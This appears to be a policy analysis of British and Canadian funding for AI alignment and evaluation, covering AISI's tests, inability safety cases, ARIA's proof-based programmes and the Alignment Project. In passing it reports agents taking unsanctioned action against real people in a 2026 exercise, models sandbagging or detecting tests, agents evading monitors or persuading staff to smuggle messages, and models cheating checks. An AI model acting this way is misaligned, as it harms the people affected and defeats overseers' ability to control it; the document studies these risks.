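Without the "other" posts, capability evaluations make up 13 of 28, or 46 per cent. Three of the nine alignment evaluations are borderline: a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, a test of whether models admit to being AI, and a comparison of ten ways to detect a model that fails tests on purpose. Two of the "other" posts could count as capability evaluations, one on using models to find faults in AISI's own computer systems and one on workers' productivity. Moving the first three to "other" and these two to capability would raise the capability share to 15 of 27, or 56 per cent.

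The count may miss a few short posts without summaries. It also gives a review of two years of testing the same weight as a small case study, so it is a poor guide to how AISI's staff spend their time. It probably understates theory most, because the alignment team also publishes in papers and on research forums such as LessWrong, where Jacob Pfau summarised one of the team's papers.

AISI shifted from mostly capability evaluations to mostly alignment evaluations during the year. Up to the end of July 2026, it posted twelve capability evaluations and six alignment evaluations. From August to November, it posted one capability evaluation, on whether AI agents could rebuild published biological software, and three alignment evaluations. All three followed from the July cyber exercise in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people. In them, AISI reported the incident, investigated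 Mythos 5's part in it, and tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour. An accident prompted the shift, and four months is too short to show that it will last.

### Measuring how well models can hack

At least seven of the 13 capability evaluations measured cyber skills. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used two years of its tests to describe how fast models were improving. In May 2026, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown about fivefold a year, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need. AISI describes the set of tasks as narrow.

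In another study, AISI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model, a government can use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare before people can download a model with the same skill.

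Ministers use such results quickly. On 13 April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made significant progress on multi-step simulated attacks. Two days later, in the open letter *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), by the trade association techUK, reported the letter alongside AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, later said that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

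In September, the AI minister gave Parliament evidence about what models can do and what they tend to do. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) cited the five-month doubling time to show how fast models' abilities were growing. To show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, he had no trend to cite and instead described incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported over the summer.

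### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff, compared with just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It does not say how many of them work on alignment. One project, the study by Souly and colleagues of whether models would sabotage safety research, had five authors. In March 2025 AISI was hiring for one team to counter misuse and two, Control and Alignment, to counter the loss of human control over AI.

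AISI describes its funding as "substantial" but gives no annual figure on its home page. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, promised it an additional £120m, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not say over how many years. If the money covered three years, it would come to £40m a year. The Alignment Project awarded a little over £27m in its whole first round, of which the British state paid at most £21.4m.

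The Treasury said the £120m would support testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention alignment. The same package included £165m for protection against biological threats and £130m for two cyber defence projects. AISI could spend some of its new money on alignment, but the government presented the package mainly as protection against attacks and disease.

### From safety to security

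The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes a stronger focus on security risks, including those to national security, and a mission now concentrated on the most serious dangers.

AISI has not neglected misalignment, though its new name might suggest a focus on hackers and terrorists. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. AISI's later work supports him. By the rule used for the count, none of the blog posts from before the change of name was an alignment evaluation, and the Alignment Project opened five months after the change.

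People who wanted the institute to study discrimination or privacy have better grounds for complaint. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose secretariat AISI helps to provide, narrowed in a similar way. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. The writing team is independent, so its decision is only indirect evidence about AISI's own priorities.

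### Why skills are easier to test

In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving arranges AI risks on a spectrum from those already present to those that may never appear. From the start, AISI could test developers' defences against misuse by attacking them. It had less to test for loss of control, because people disagreed about whether and how it would happen, and no developer had yet built a defence.

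That has begun to change. Irving notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now use monitors to review what their agents have done. Three of the five posts on safeguards that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in the past year were about testing monitors. In the latest, from November 2026, AISI warns that the choice of simulated attacks can make such a test misleading. AISI began to test these defences on real products once companies had built them, as Irving's account would predict.

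In alignment, the protection is the model's own tendency to behave well rather than a separate defence that a tester could attack, so the tester has to put the model in a situation where it might misbehave and see what it does. The result is also harder to score. In a typical hacking challenge, the model has to find hidden text that it can reach only by breaking in, and a computer can check the answer. But it takes a careful reader to decide whether a model working as a research assistant sabotaged a project or merely did it badly.

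AISI's origins also gave it a reason to start by evaluating capabilities. Rishi Sunak, who founded it as prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalls them warning that the technology was improving ever faster and would have major consequences for the state, jobs and national security. He needed to know what the models could do before he could decide how to respond.

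### What follows if a model can't do it

Capability evaluations can be evidence of safety in their own right. An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the model being unable to cause the harm, whatever its aims. AISI published a template in November 2024 for the part of such a case that deals with cyber attacks. In outline, an inability argument runs as follows:

1. To cause the harm, somebody would need the model to do at least one of a list of tasks.
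2. The tests are no harder than those tasks.
3. The model failed the tests, although the testers did all they could to help it succeed.
4. Nobody who uses the model will get much more out of it than the testers did.
5. The model therefore cannot cause the harm, whatever it or its user is trying to do.

A regulator can accept this conclusion without knowing how the model would behave when unobserved. The claim is definite, other testers with access to the model can repeat the work, and a hacking task has a natural pass mark. Alignment evaluations do not yet have all of these advantages.

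But success in these tests is more informative than failure, because a model that fails to complete an attack may only have lacked time, tools or a good prompt. Capability evaluations are therefore stronger evidence for imposing a restriction than for lifting one.

Capability tests may measure the wrong thing or stop too soon. The AI Security Institute (AISI) helped review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that popular ones often do not reliably measure what their designers intended. Standard evaluations also limit how much computing power an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the limit changed both the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and how fast the best models appeared to improve. A company that wanted a reassuring result could get one by setting a low limit.

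A model might also fail a test on purpose. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that when models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour, even full access to their internal numbers and training records does not solve the problem. This may be too pessimistic about tests of skill, because testers can train a model to do its best and see whether its scores jump. Still, an inability argument depends partly on alignment, because testers need some reason to believe that the model was trying.

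Users may get a model to do more after its release, especially if they can download it and train it further. A developer can guard against this by keeping dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model never learns dangerous skills. One paper by AISI and the research group EleutherAI found that such filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times better than defences added later. AISI's 2026 study of open-weight protein models also found filtering effective, but the effect did not necessarily last once users retrained the model.

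### An argument with an expiry date

Even a sound inability argument applies only to the model tested. Suppose the easiest route to some harm requires completing a task of length *H*, and the best current models can reliably complete tasks of length *L*. If *L* doubles every *D* months, models will reach *H* in *D* × log₂(*H*/*L*) months.

For example, if a harm takes 40 hours of expert work and models can complete five-hour tasks, the length of task they can complete must double three times. At AISI's rate of one doubling every five months, that takes 15 months. If the testers used too little computing power and the models could already complete ten-hour tasks, only ten months remain. The tasks are invented, and a trend on a narrow set of tests may not continue, but the calculation shows that a regulator could have little more than a year even when models can do only one-eighth of the necessary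 work.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The companies could no longer argue that the models were unable to help, so they had to argue that the safeguards would stop them from helping.

That replacement works less well when the danger is the model's own behaviour. A filter can stop a chatbot from answering a terrorist's questions, but an agent has to use powerful tools to do its job. Its developer can only monitor it, limit what it can reach, or show that it would not misuse the tools. Once the agent can evade the monitoring and the limits, the developer can rely only on evidence that it is aligned.

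Evaluators also need access to every new model to repeat the tests. In September 2026, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. If the report is correct, AISI could not have made or checked an inability argument for that model, where one was most needed.

If outside reviewers agree with a company that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because they are not capable enough, a regulator could reasonably let those models stay in use. The review would be much weaker evidence about their successors, because it would not show whether the company's alignment training and monitoring could prevent a more capable model from causing a catastrophe.

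### Do other institutes show the same balance?

AISI and its foreign counterparts belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The new name refers to testing rather than safety.

The network's joint work is mostly about how to test models. In July 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. They met in Seoul a year later to continue agreeing on good practice in evaluation. AISI's agreement with its Australian counterpart also covers good practice in evaluation, along with the exchange of research findings.

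Its work with the United States has been similar. The two countries' institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release in late 2024. The American institute has since dropped "safety" from its name too, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation showing that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber skills.

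These examples come from AISI's own announcements, so they cover the institutes' work with Britain better than the work each does alone. Joint projects may also favour capability tests for the reason Irving gives. Governments can agree on how to score a hacking task even if they disagree about whether an AI system would ever act against its developers. Canadian public bodies and Australia's institute both back the Alignment Project, so their interest in AI safety extends beyond these joint tests.

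## What have other public funders commissioned?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the British public bodies behind the Alignment Project, started its own AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024, a year before that fund opened. The programme has a budget of £59m, more than twice what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. At the launch, ARIA hoped to develop safety guarantees for AI like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

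AISI's tests and the debate safety case both assess how far people can trust a model. ARIA instead planned to let an untrusted model do useful work and to accept the result only if it came with a proof of safety. A regulator could then judge the proof, whose validity doesn't depend on the model's aims.

### Every condition instead of a sample

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan that launched the programme, started from the limits of evaluations. An evaluator estimates how often a model's answers are unsafe and approves the model if the rate is below some limit, but users will enter prompts the evaluator never tried and connect the model to other software in ways nobody tested.

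David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a stronger statement, that for every starting condition in an infinite set of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most *p*. It would also deal with evaluation awareness, because the limit covers real use as well as tests.

Testing a sample of conditions cannot establish a claim about every condition, so such a claim needs a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and others, 2024) defines the three things the proof requires. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

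In ARIA's original design, AI systems would help people write the world model and the specification, and search for the proof. A much simpler program, the proof checker, would accept or reject any proof they found. Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper".

### A proof about a water tank

Suppose a town lets an AI system control the drain of a water tank 100 centimetres deep. In the world model, rain raises the level by at most 2 centimetres a minute, an open drain lowers it by 5, and the controller can open or close the drain once a minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The AI writes a control program that opens the drain if the level is above 90 centimetres at the start of a minute, and otherwise keeps it closed.

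An evaluator would run the program through a thousand simulated storms. For a proof, the AI offers a claim that the checker can confirm: if the level is 92 or lower at the start of a minute, it is 92 or lower at the end. There are two cases:

- If the level is 90 or lower, the drain is closed and rain adds at most 2, so the level ends at 92 or lower.
- If the level is between 90 and 92, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 3, so it ends at 89 or lower.

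A tank that starts at 92 or lower therefore never rises above 92, in any sequence of storms the world model allows. The checker needed only two sums to establish this for infinitely many storms. The AI had the harder job of finding the number 92, or its equivalent in a real system with thousands of variables. Dalrymple wanted a checker simple enough for people to verify by hand, so that nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof.

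The tank's controller is a few lines of code. It is much harder to prove anything about a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Dalrymple proposed training networks so that proofs about them would be easier to find. Another option was to let a network take an action only if a quick check showed that a simpler backup controller could return the system to safety afterwards.

Few real systems can meet a specification that contains the word "never", so Dalrymple's example sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have escaped harm if it had done nothing. This limit doesn't cover a flood that the controller merely fails to prevent. A town that bought the controller to prevent floods might want a stricter rule, and somebody has to choose the rule before work on a proof can begin.

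### When the rain is heavier than the model allows

The main objection to this approach is that a proof is only as reliable as its world model. If rain raises the level by 6 centimetres a minute, faster than the proof assumed, a tank at 90 reaches 96 in the first minute, while the drain is closed. It then rises by 1 centimetre a minute with the drain open and overflows in the sixth minute, even though the proof contains no error.

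A regulator has to add together the risk that the proof allows and the risk that the model is wrong. If the proof limits the chance of harm to 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, the regulator can conclude only that the risk is below about 1 per cent. More work on the proof would hardly change that figure.

Weather records would not help much either. By the rule used earlier for clean test runs, the modeller would need about 30,000 years of records without a breach to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rain exceeds the limit in fewer than one year in 10,000. The modeller needs to know how the system works, such as the size of the gutter that feeds the tank, which limits the inflow however hard it rains.

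Dalrymple answered that people must be able to read the world model, and that teams would audit every change to it, much as programmers review one another's code. Where nobody knows a value or even its probability, the model can also state a range, and the proof must then hold across that range. The tank's program would still pass if the modeller raised the assumed limit on rain from 2 centimetres a minute to 5. No program could pass for long storms above 5, because the drain could not keep up. The regulator would at least learn how much margin the town has.

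A third answer is to keep checking the model after release. Monitoring software would compare what happens with what the model allows and raise an alarm if they differ. In the 6-centimetre storm, it would detect the problem after one minute, leaving about four minutes to open an emergency valve. In a 12-centimetre storm, a tank at 90 would overflow before the first reading. Monitoring therefore protects against surprises that develop slowly enough for people or machines to respond.

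Dalrymple also limited ARIA's first tests of the method to problems that scientists already understand in principle and whose outcomes are not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. His examples included balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain and planning clinical trials, which are difficult mostly because they have so many interacting parts.

These answers make a bad world model less likely and less harmful, but they do not give the probability that the model is wrong. They are most convincing for machinery, because an engineer can write down what it means for a grid to be stable. Nobody has a mathematical model of all the ways a general-purpose assistant could mislead its user.

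The specification can also be wrong. An AI that permanently empties the tank satisfies the rule against overflowing but leaves the town without water. The checker is useful only once someone has written down everything the town intends. Ammann accepts in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme now funds tools that help people find gaps in their specifications, for example by showing them an unexpected case that their wording permits.

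### The £18m grant that ARIA cancelled

ARIA divided the original programme into three parts: mathematical and software tools, the AI systems that would use them, and applications. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered an £18m grant to one organisation for the second part, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals.

ARIA then cancelled the competition and put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities that the £18m was meant to develop. He also now thought it more likely than not that ARIA would find no proposal worth funding.

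By April 2025, nine teams had begun work on guarantees for particular industries, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA later let them finish but dropped the planned second phase, in which some would have built working systems, and moved the focus to cyber security. ARIA says in *Safeguarded AI* that it made the change because AI progress had disproved one of the programme's assumptions, that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. A gatekeeper is harder to sell when anyone can use a powerful model without it, because customers then have to want the guarantee itself.

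The original plan depended on governments and companies wanting it. Dalrymple had sketched a game-theory model in which the leading players would have reason to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees, if the work took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems produced more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Ammann's revised plan says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

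This is a large change for a regulator. An AI system would have had to pass the gatekeeper before anyone used it, whereas the current programme produces tools that developers can choose whether to use.

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, had taken over as director by April 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). A funder's links to AI companies matter less when it produces proofs that anyone can check than when it produces expert opinions, but they could still affect which systems and properties it pays people to study.

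### What the programme has delivered

Much of the early money went to mathematicians and computer scientists. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, whose joint task is to define a language in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and proofs. Together they are meant to produce a single document about as long as a dissertation. By September 2026, ARIA had marked at least seven of the projects as closed. In 2025 it offered software developers a further £14.2m to turn the theory into a working platform, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

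The language has to be unusually general. A power station combines software that changes in steps, turbines that change smoothly, and weather that, unlike most of the equipment, is partly random. Engineers have a separate mathematical notation for each kind of behaviour. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases, which gave very different organisations one way to store and query their records.

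ARIA highlights one of the application teams, led by the start-up HASH, which studies the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of their work, and identified the most promising uses. In late 2026 it was still building and testing systems with industrial partners.

That is well short of Dalrymple's original goal, which was to demonstrate, in at least one field, an AI system that came with a guarantee, outperformed existing methods and would be worth billions of pounds if fully adopted. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so a demonstration is still possible, but ARIA has cancelled the phase that would have funded it for physical systems.

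### Proofs that could contain an AI agent

ARIA's newest awards total £22m for eight cyber security projects, an average of £2.75m each, about six times the Alignment Project's average. The teams will use AI to write proofs about real software and hardware, from code on millions of Android phones to systems that contain AI agents. ARIA asks for components with machine-checked security properties and clearly stated assumptions in its open call for further teams. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system.

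There is good evidence that proofs of this kind can work. About a decade ago, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. Ammann reports that verified components from that work withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. The drawback was the effort of writing proofs by hand, which grows quickly with the size of the software. ARIA expects AI to reduce that effort.

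The attackers are important to the design because they look for whatever the specification left out, whereas a proof can show only that software meets its specification. If they break into a verified system, they have probably found a false assumption, which the next team can correct. The attacks provide some of the evidence about the world model that a proof cannot.

A verified container would help with one claim in the debate safety case, which describes a hypothetical agent working in a data centre with no outside connection. A developer could support that claim with a proof that no message can leave by the network. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between parts of the power grid and other critical systems that now run over the internet. Such a proof would not cover an employee whom the agent persuades to carry a message out.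 It also would not have prevented AISI's incident in July 2026, because the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet.

Proofs could also improve the training of AI models. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a program must be correct in all cases, not only the tested ones. The model could still cheat by weakening the specification, so a person would have to control the specification.

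ARIA set out to reduce the need to trust AI, but it has not removed that need. Ammann says that how much AI can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She lists as an open question whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". An AI that helps to write a world model could leave out a hazard, by mistake or on purpose, and every later proof would then be valid but misleading. ARIA's programme therefore still needs alignment research, even though it also offers an alternative to it.

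### How a proof could reach a regulator

In her plan, Ammann considers how somebody outside the company could come to rely on the result, a problem the Alignment Project left to its applicants. Her first example is a regulator deciding whether to accept a vendor's safety case. The regulator needs to know that the proof is about the system on sale, not an earlier or simpler version, and to be able to check it without seeing trade secrets.

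Cryptographers have a partial solution to the second problem. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company might use one to show that its controller meets a published specification while keeping the code secret. Ammann says adapting such methods to systems of this size needs more research. ARIA has also invited social scientists as well as engineers to study how institutions should use verified results.

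If that research succeeds, an outsider could repeat the check with little effort, which is seldom possible with an evaluation. The result would be a clear yes or no. A public body would still have to choose the specification and the limit *p*, and ARIA is funding research on how to make that choice fairly for the people it affects.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA's second programme, Scaling Trust, deals with AI agents that act for different people. If one person's agent negotiates a price with another's, each owner needs to know that the other side will keep the bargain and that their own agent will not give away private information. The programme has nearly £50m to develop tools and theory that would give owners this assurance.

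ARIA's *Funded projects* for the programme lists seven teams for tools and two for theory. Some of the tools would let agents agree on rules for an exchange or find weaknesses in those rules. A team at Cambridge is studying how to put a hidden signature into a robot's movements, so that others can tell which control policy it follows. Later teams can apply for between £100,000 and £3m for projects of three to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

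The theory projects come closer to the problem of alignment evidence. One studies "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time, its user still can't tell which answers are wrong. With proofs, the user can accept the answers that pass the check and discard the rest, without relying on the model's average accuracy. The method suits questions with a precise mathematical answer. Like rewinding, it would establish only that a particular answer is correct.

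ARIA also plans a competition in the Arena, which its *Scaling Trust* describes as a physical site in Britain where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, and the strongest teams will share prizes worth several million pounds. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists a budget of up to £10m over up to three years for designing and building the Arena.

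The prizes are a stronger form of demand than a grant, but they will mainly reward the ability of agents and tools to coordinate securely while others try to exploit them. The organisers could also learn something about an agent's tendencies by recording whether it cheats when it has the chance. They would face the same difficulty as AISI did with its simulated attacks, because an agent that knows it is in a competition may treat cheating as part of the game. But real money and real products should make the competition closer to ordinary use than a simulation is.

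### Canada's share, and an American call

Canada pays for alignment research through CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. The institute is separate from the American centre, which is also abbreviated CAISI. In February 2026 Brooks announced that CIFAR would put 1 million Canadian dollars into the Alignment Project, for the four Canadian projects described earlier.

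The first year of those four grants costs $660,000. If the rest of the million is also for grants, it would pay for a second year of only two of the four. The contribution is worth roughly half a million pounds. If the Alignment Project's £27m includes it, the maximum the British state can have paid is lower by that amount.

Canada funds alignment as one part of AI safety. The four alignment projects brought CIFAR's safety programme to 16 projects, and the others go well beyond alignment. CIFAR's recent announcements include work on faked evidence in court and on unequal treatment of languages. A month after the alignment grants, it announced a similar sum, over $1m, for the social side of AI safety.

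The White House called for funding similar to the Alignment Project a week before that fund opened, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The call, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, was for research on control and on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Researchers receive no money from such a call until an agency offers grants.

### What each programme is meant to produce

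The table covers British and Canadian programmes with a published budget and a stated purpose, and includes the Alignment Project for comparison. Countries not listed may also fund research.

| Funder and programme | Sum | Years | Output sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | 2024 to 2027 | guarantee |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | nearly £50m | from 2026 | guarantee, with practical tools |
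| ARIA, Scaling Trust Arena | up to £10m to build | from 2026, for up to three years | capability measure |
| CIFAR, Canadian projects in the Alignment Project | 1m Canadian dollars | from 2026, for one or two years | alignment measure and guarantee |
| AISI and partners, Alignment Project | over £27m | from 2025 | alignment measure, guarantee and training methods |

The rows overlap because the Arena is part of Scaling Trust and the Canadian grants are part of the Alignment Project. ARIA's two programmes have about £109m, four times the Alignment Project's first round. Nearly all of ARIA's money is for guarantees and the tools to produce them. These guarantees mostly cover the software around an AI system, or a controller with one well-defined job. A regulator could therefore ask the maker of a grid controller for a proof long before it could ask the maker of a general-purpose assistant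 for one.

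## Is the funding large and steady enough to act as a demand signal?

A company that could develop a test of alignment has to guess whether anyone will buy it. Suppose development costs £2m and has a 50 per cent chance of producing a working test, which would earn £10m if the law required AI developers to use it and nothing otherwise. The company can expect to make money only if the chance of such a law is above 40 per cent, since 0.5 × 0.4 × £10m is £2m. A £1m grant towards its costs would lower that threshold to 20 per cent.

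The grant would help the company even if the government never intended to buy anything, so it is a demand signal only if it also makes a law or another buyer seem more likely. University researchers similarly guess whether there will still be grants and jobs in alignment when their current project ends.

### Four times the money for one non-profit

When the Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15m, Transformer called it "a meaningful addition to the ecosystem" and compared it with about $12m from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now gives much more. In 2026 it granted $160m to a single non-profit, Resolution. Of this, $108m is unconditional, and $52m depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs.

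Comparing the fund with what AI companies spend is harder, because there is no public figure for their alignment budgets. Goldberg (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that 99 per cent of corporate investment goes to making models smarter and 1 per cent to safety. His remark is not an accounting of actual spending, and safety covers more than alignment. If his split were right, a company that invested $10bn a year would spend $100m on safety.

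Companies' support for outside researchers is better documented. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the industry body's fund gave more than $5m to 11 grantees. Their work ranges from biosecurity to monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, so only some of it concerns alignment.

The table uses a rate of $1.34 to the pound. OpenAI used about that rate to value its $7.5m donation to the Alignment Project at £5.6m, and so did Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* to convert AISI's extra £120m.

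| Money | Pounds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | over £27m | over $36m |
| British state's share of it, at most | £21.4m | $29m |
| Resolution, unconditional part | £81m | $108m |
| Resolution, full grant | £119m | $160m |
| AI Safety Fund, 11 grants | over £3.7m | over $5m |
| AISI, extra money announced in October 2026 | £120m | $161m |

The unconditional part of Resolution's grant is three times as large as the Alignment Project's first round, and the full grant is more than four times as large. The gap between Resolution's grant and British state funding looks smaller if ARIA's £109m is included, though most of that money pays for proofs about the software around AI systems.

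The gap is wider per researcher. The Alignment Project's average grant is about $600,000 for a whole team. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028, so its unconditional money comes to $1.35m to $2.7m per person, including computing. It promises salaries well above those at universities and most non-profits, though it won't match the shares AI companies offer.

An economist who needs a research assistant and a year of computing may find £450,000 ample, and could well switch to alignment research for it. Experienced alignment researchers have better offers, so the fund's size makes it a stronger signal to people outside the field than to those already in it.

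### The round that did not open

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that applications for the next round would open "this summer". It said the response to the first round made it optimistic about what the field could achieve with "sustained support". In March it repeated that it expected to reopen applications in the summer. By August it said on the fund's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. No second round had opened by 5 December.

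People had good reason to expect a second round. Even the original guidance to applicants headed its timetable "Key dates for Round 1". About 740 applicants had missed out on funding, and some of them may have spent the spring improving a proposal. They would have lost only time, but a university that had planned to hire someone because it expected money from the next round would have a larger problem.

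The grants are short, so renewal matters. Projects were generally to last six to 24 months, so those that began soon after the February announcement will end between August 2026 and early 2028. A professor with a two-year grant who wants to supervise a four-year doctorate must find funding for the other two years elsewhere. Researchers in many fields accept short grants because they expect another competition next year, but alignment researchers now have less reason to expect one.

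AISI's announcements have both understated and overstated its spending. The Alignment Project's first round grew from £15m to £27m, but the Systemic Safety Grants paid out at most £4m of the £8.5m that ministers had announced.

AISI could afford another round of grants. In October HM Treasury promised it the extra £120m, and a round the size of the first would take less than a quarter of that, even if AISI paid for the whole round alone. But the Treasury did not mention grants, so researchers cannot tell whether to expect any.

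Philanthropic money may be no steadier. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so Resolution's funding could be at risk if Coefficient changes its priorities. Private donors can act faster, though. Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after the first conversation, whereas AISI's timetable allowed up to ten weeks between the application deadline and a decision. The comparison is a little unfair to AISI, which had to choose among more than 800 applications instead of negotiating with one organisation.

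### Irving and his colleagues leave

In May 2026 Geoffrey Irving, by then AISI's chief scientist, announced that he would leave. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start an alignment non-profit there. He had mixed feelings about leaving, called AISI his favourite job so far, and said he would keep advising it.

The non-profit launched in June as Sequent and later became Resolution. Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. More of the team's researchers joined them. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn.

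Resolution gives two reasons for staying independent of AI companies. The first is that "we might need to yell". Its research may find only obstacles to alignment, and it thinks outsiders can warn the public about them more loudly than company employees can. The second is that it considers most of the companies' safety research purely experimental, a narrowness Irving had already criticised. A researcher who joined a company to try something different might soon be diverted to urgent work on current models. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organisation's freedom to raise the alarm if leading AI companies do something dangerous, in *Import AI 461*.

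Resolution also explains why it wants to be large. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that share ideas only every six months can build on one another's work about six times, while researchers in one building can do so every week. A large organisation can also afford the security that AI companies may demand before they give outsiders access to unreleased models. Much of Resolution's plan also depends on having AI systems do research, which takes a lot of computing power.

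None of these is a complaint about working for a government, and Irving argues that more people should do so. He says AISI's research turns into policy unusually directly because its staff can talk to senior decision makers who want to understand AI. In his first days there, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at the 2024 summit. He adds that bureaucratic friction at AISI has eased in many ways, since a team that gets results earns more freedom. He ends by inviting experienced researchers to apply for his old job.

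Less is known about the team he left, and there is no public count of how many alignment researchers left or stayed. In August the AI Security Institute (AISI) was still offering grant-holders support from its alignment team. AISI staff later published their investigations of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the institute has not given up alignment research. AISI's notice about the second round did not mention the departures, and the order of events is not evidence that one caused the other.

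The departures could still affect the first round's projects, because the fund promised grantees an AISI researcher to discuss their work with. The departures could also make it harder for the state to judge what it has paid for, since a proof about debate is of little use to officials if nobody can tell them whether its assumptions are plausible. Resolution acknowledges that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that it may make the shortage worse. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI already offers less than the private sector, so it will find it hard to compete on pay.

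### Who is sending the signal?

OpenAI's £5.6m is about 21 per cent of the Alignment Project's £27m and nearly half of the £12m that new partners added in February. If the total includes Amazon's computing credits at their full value of £5m, OpenAI and Amazon together supplied 39 per cent. Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners, but the size of their contributions is not public.

AI developers are possible customers for alignment tools, so to a toolmaker this money might look like a better sign of demand than a government grant. But AI developers have little reason to want a test that could keep their own models off the market. If they influenced which projects were funded, the fund might neglect such tests, which a regulator would need most.

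The fund's rules make that influence possible because each funder may score applications by its own criteria. The AI Security Institute's guidance contains no exception for proposals that would test a funder's own models.

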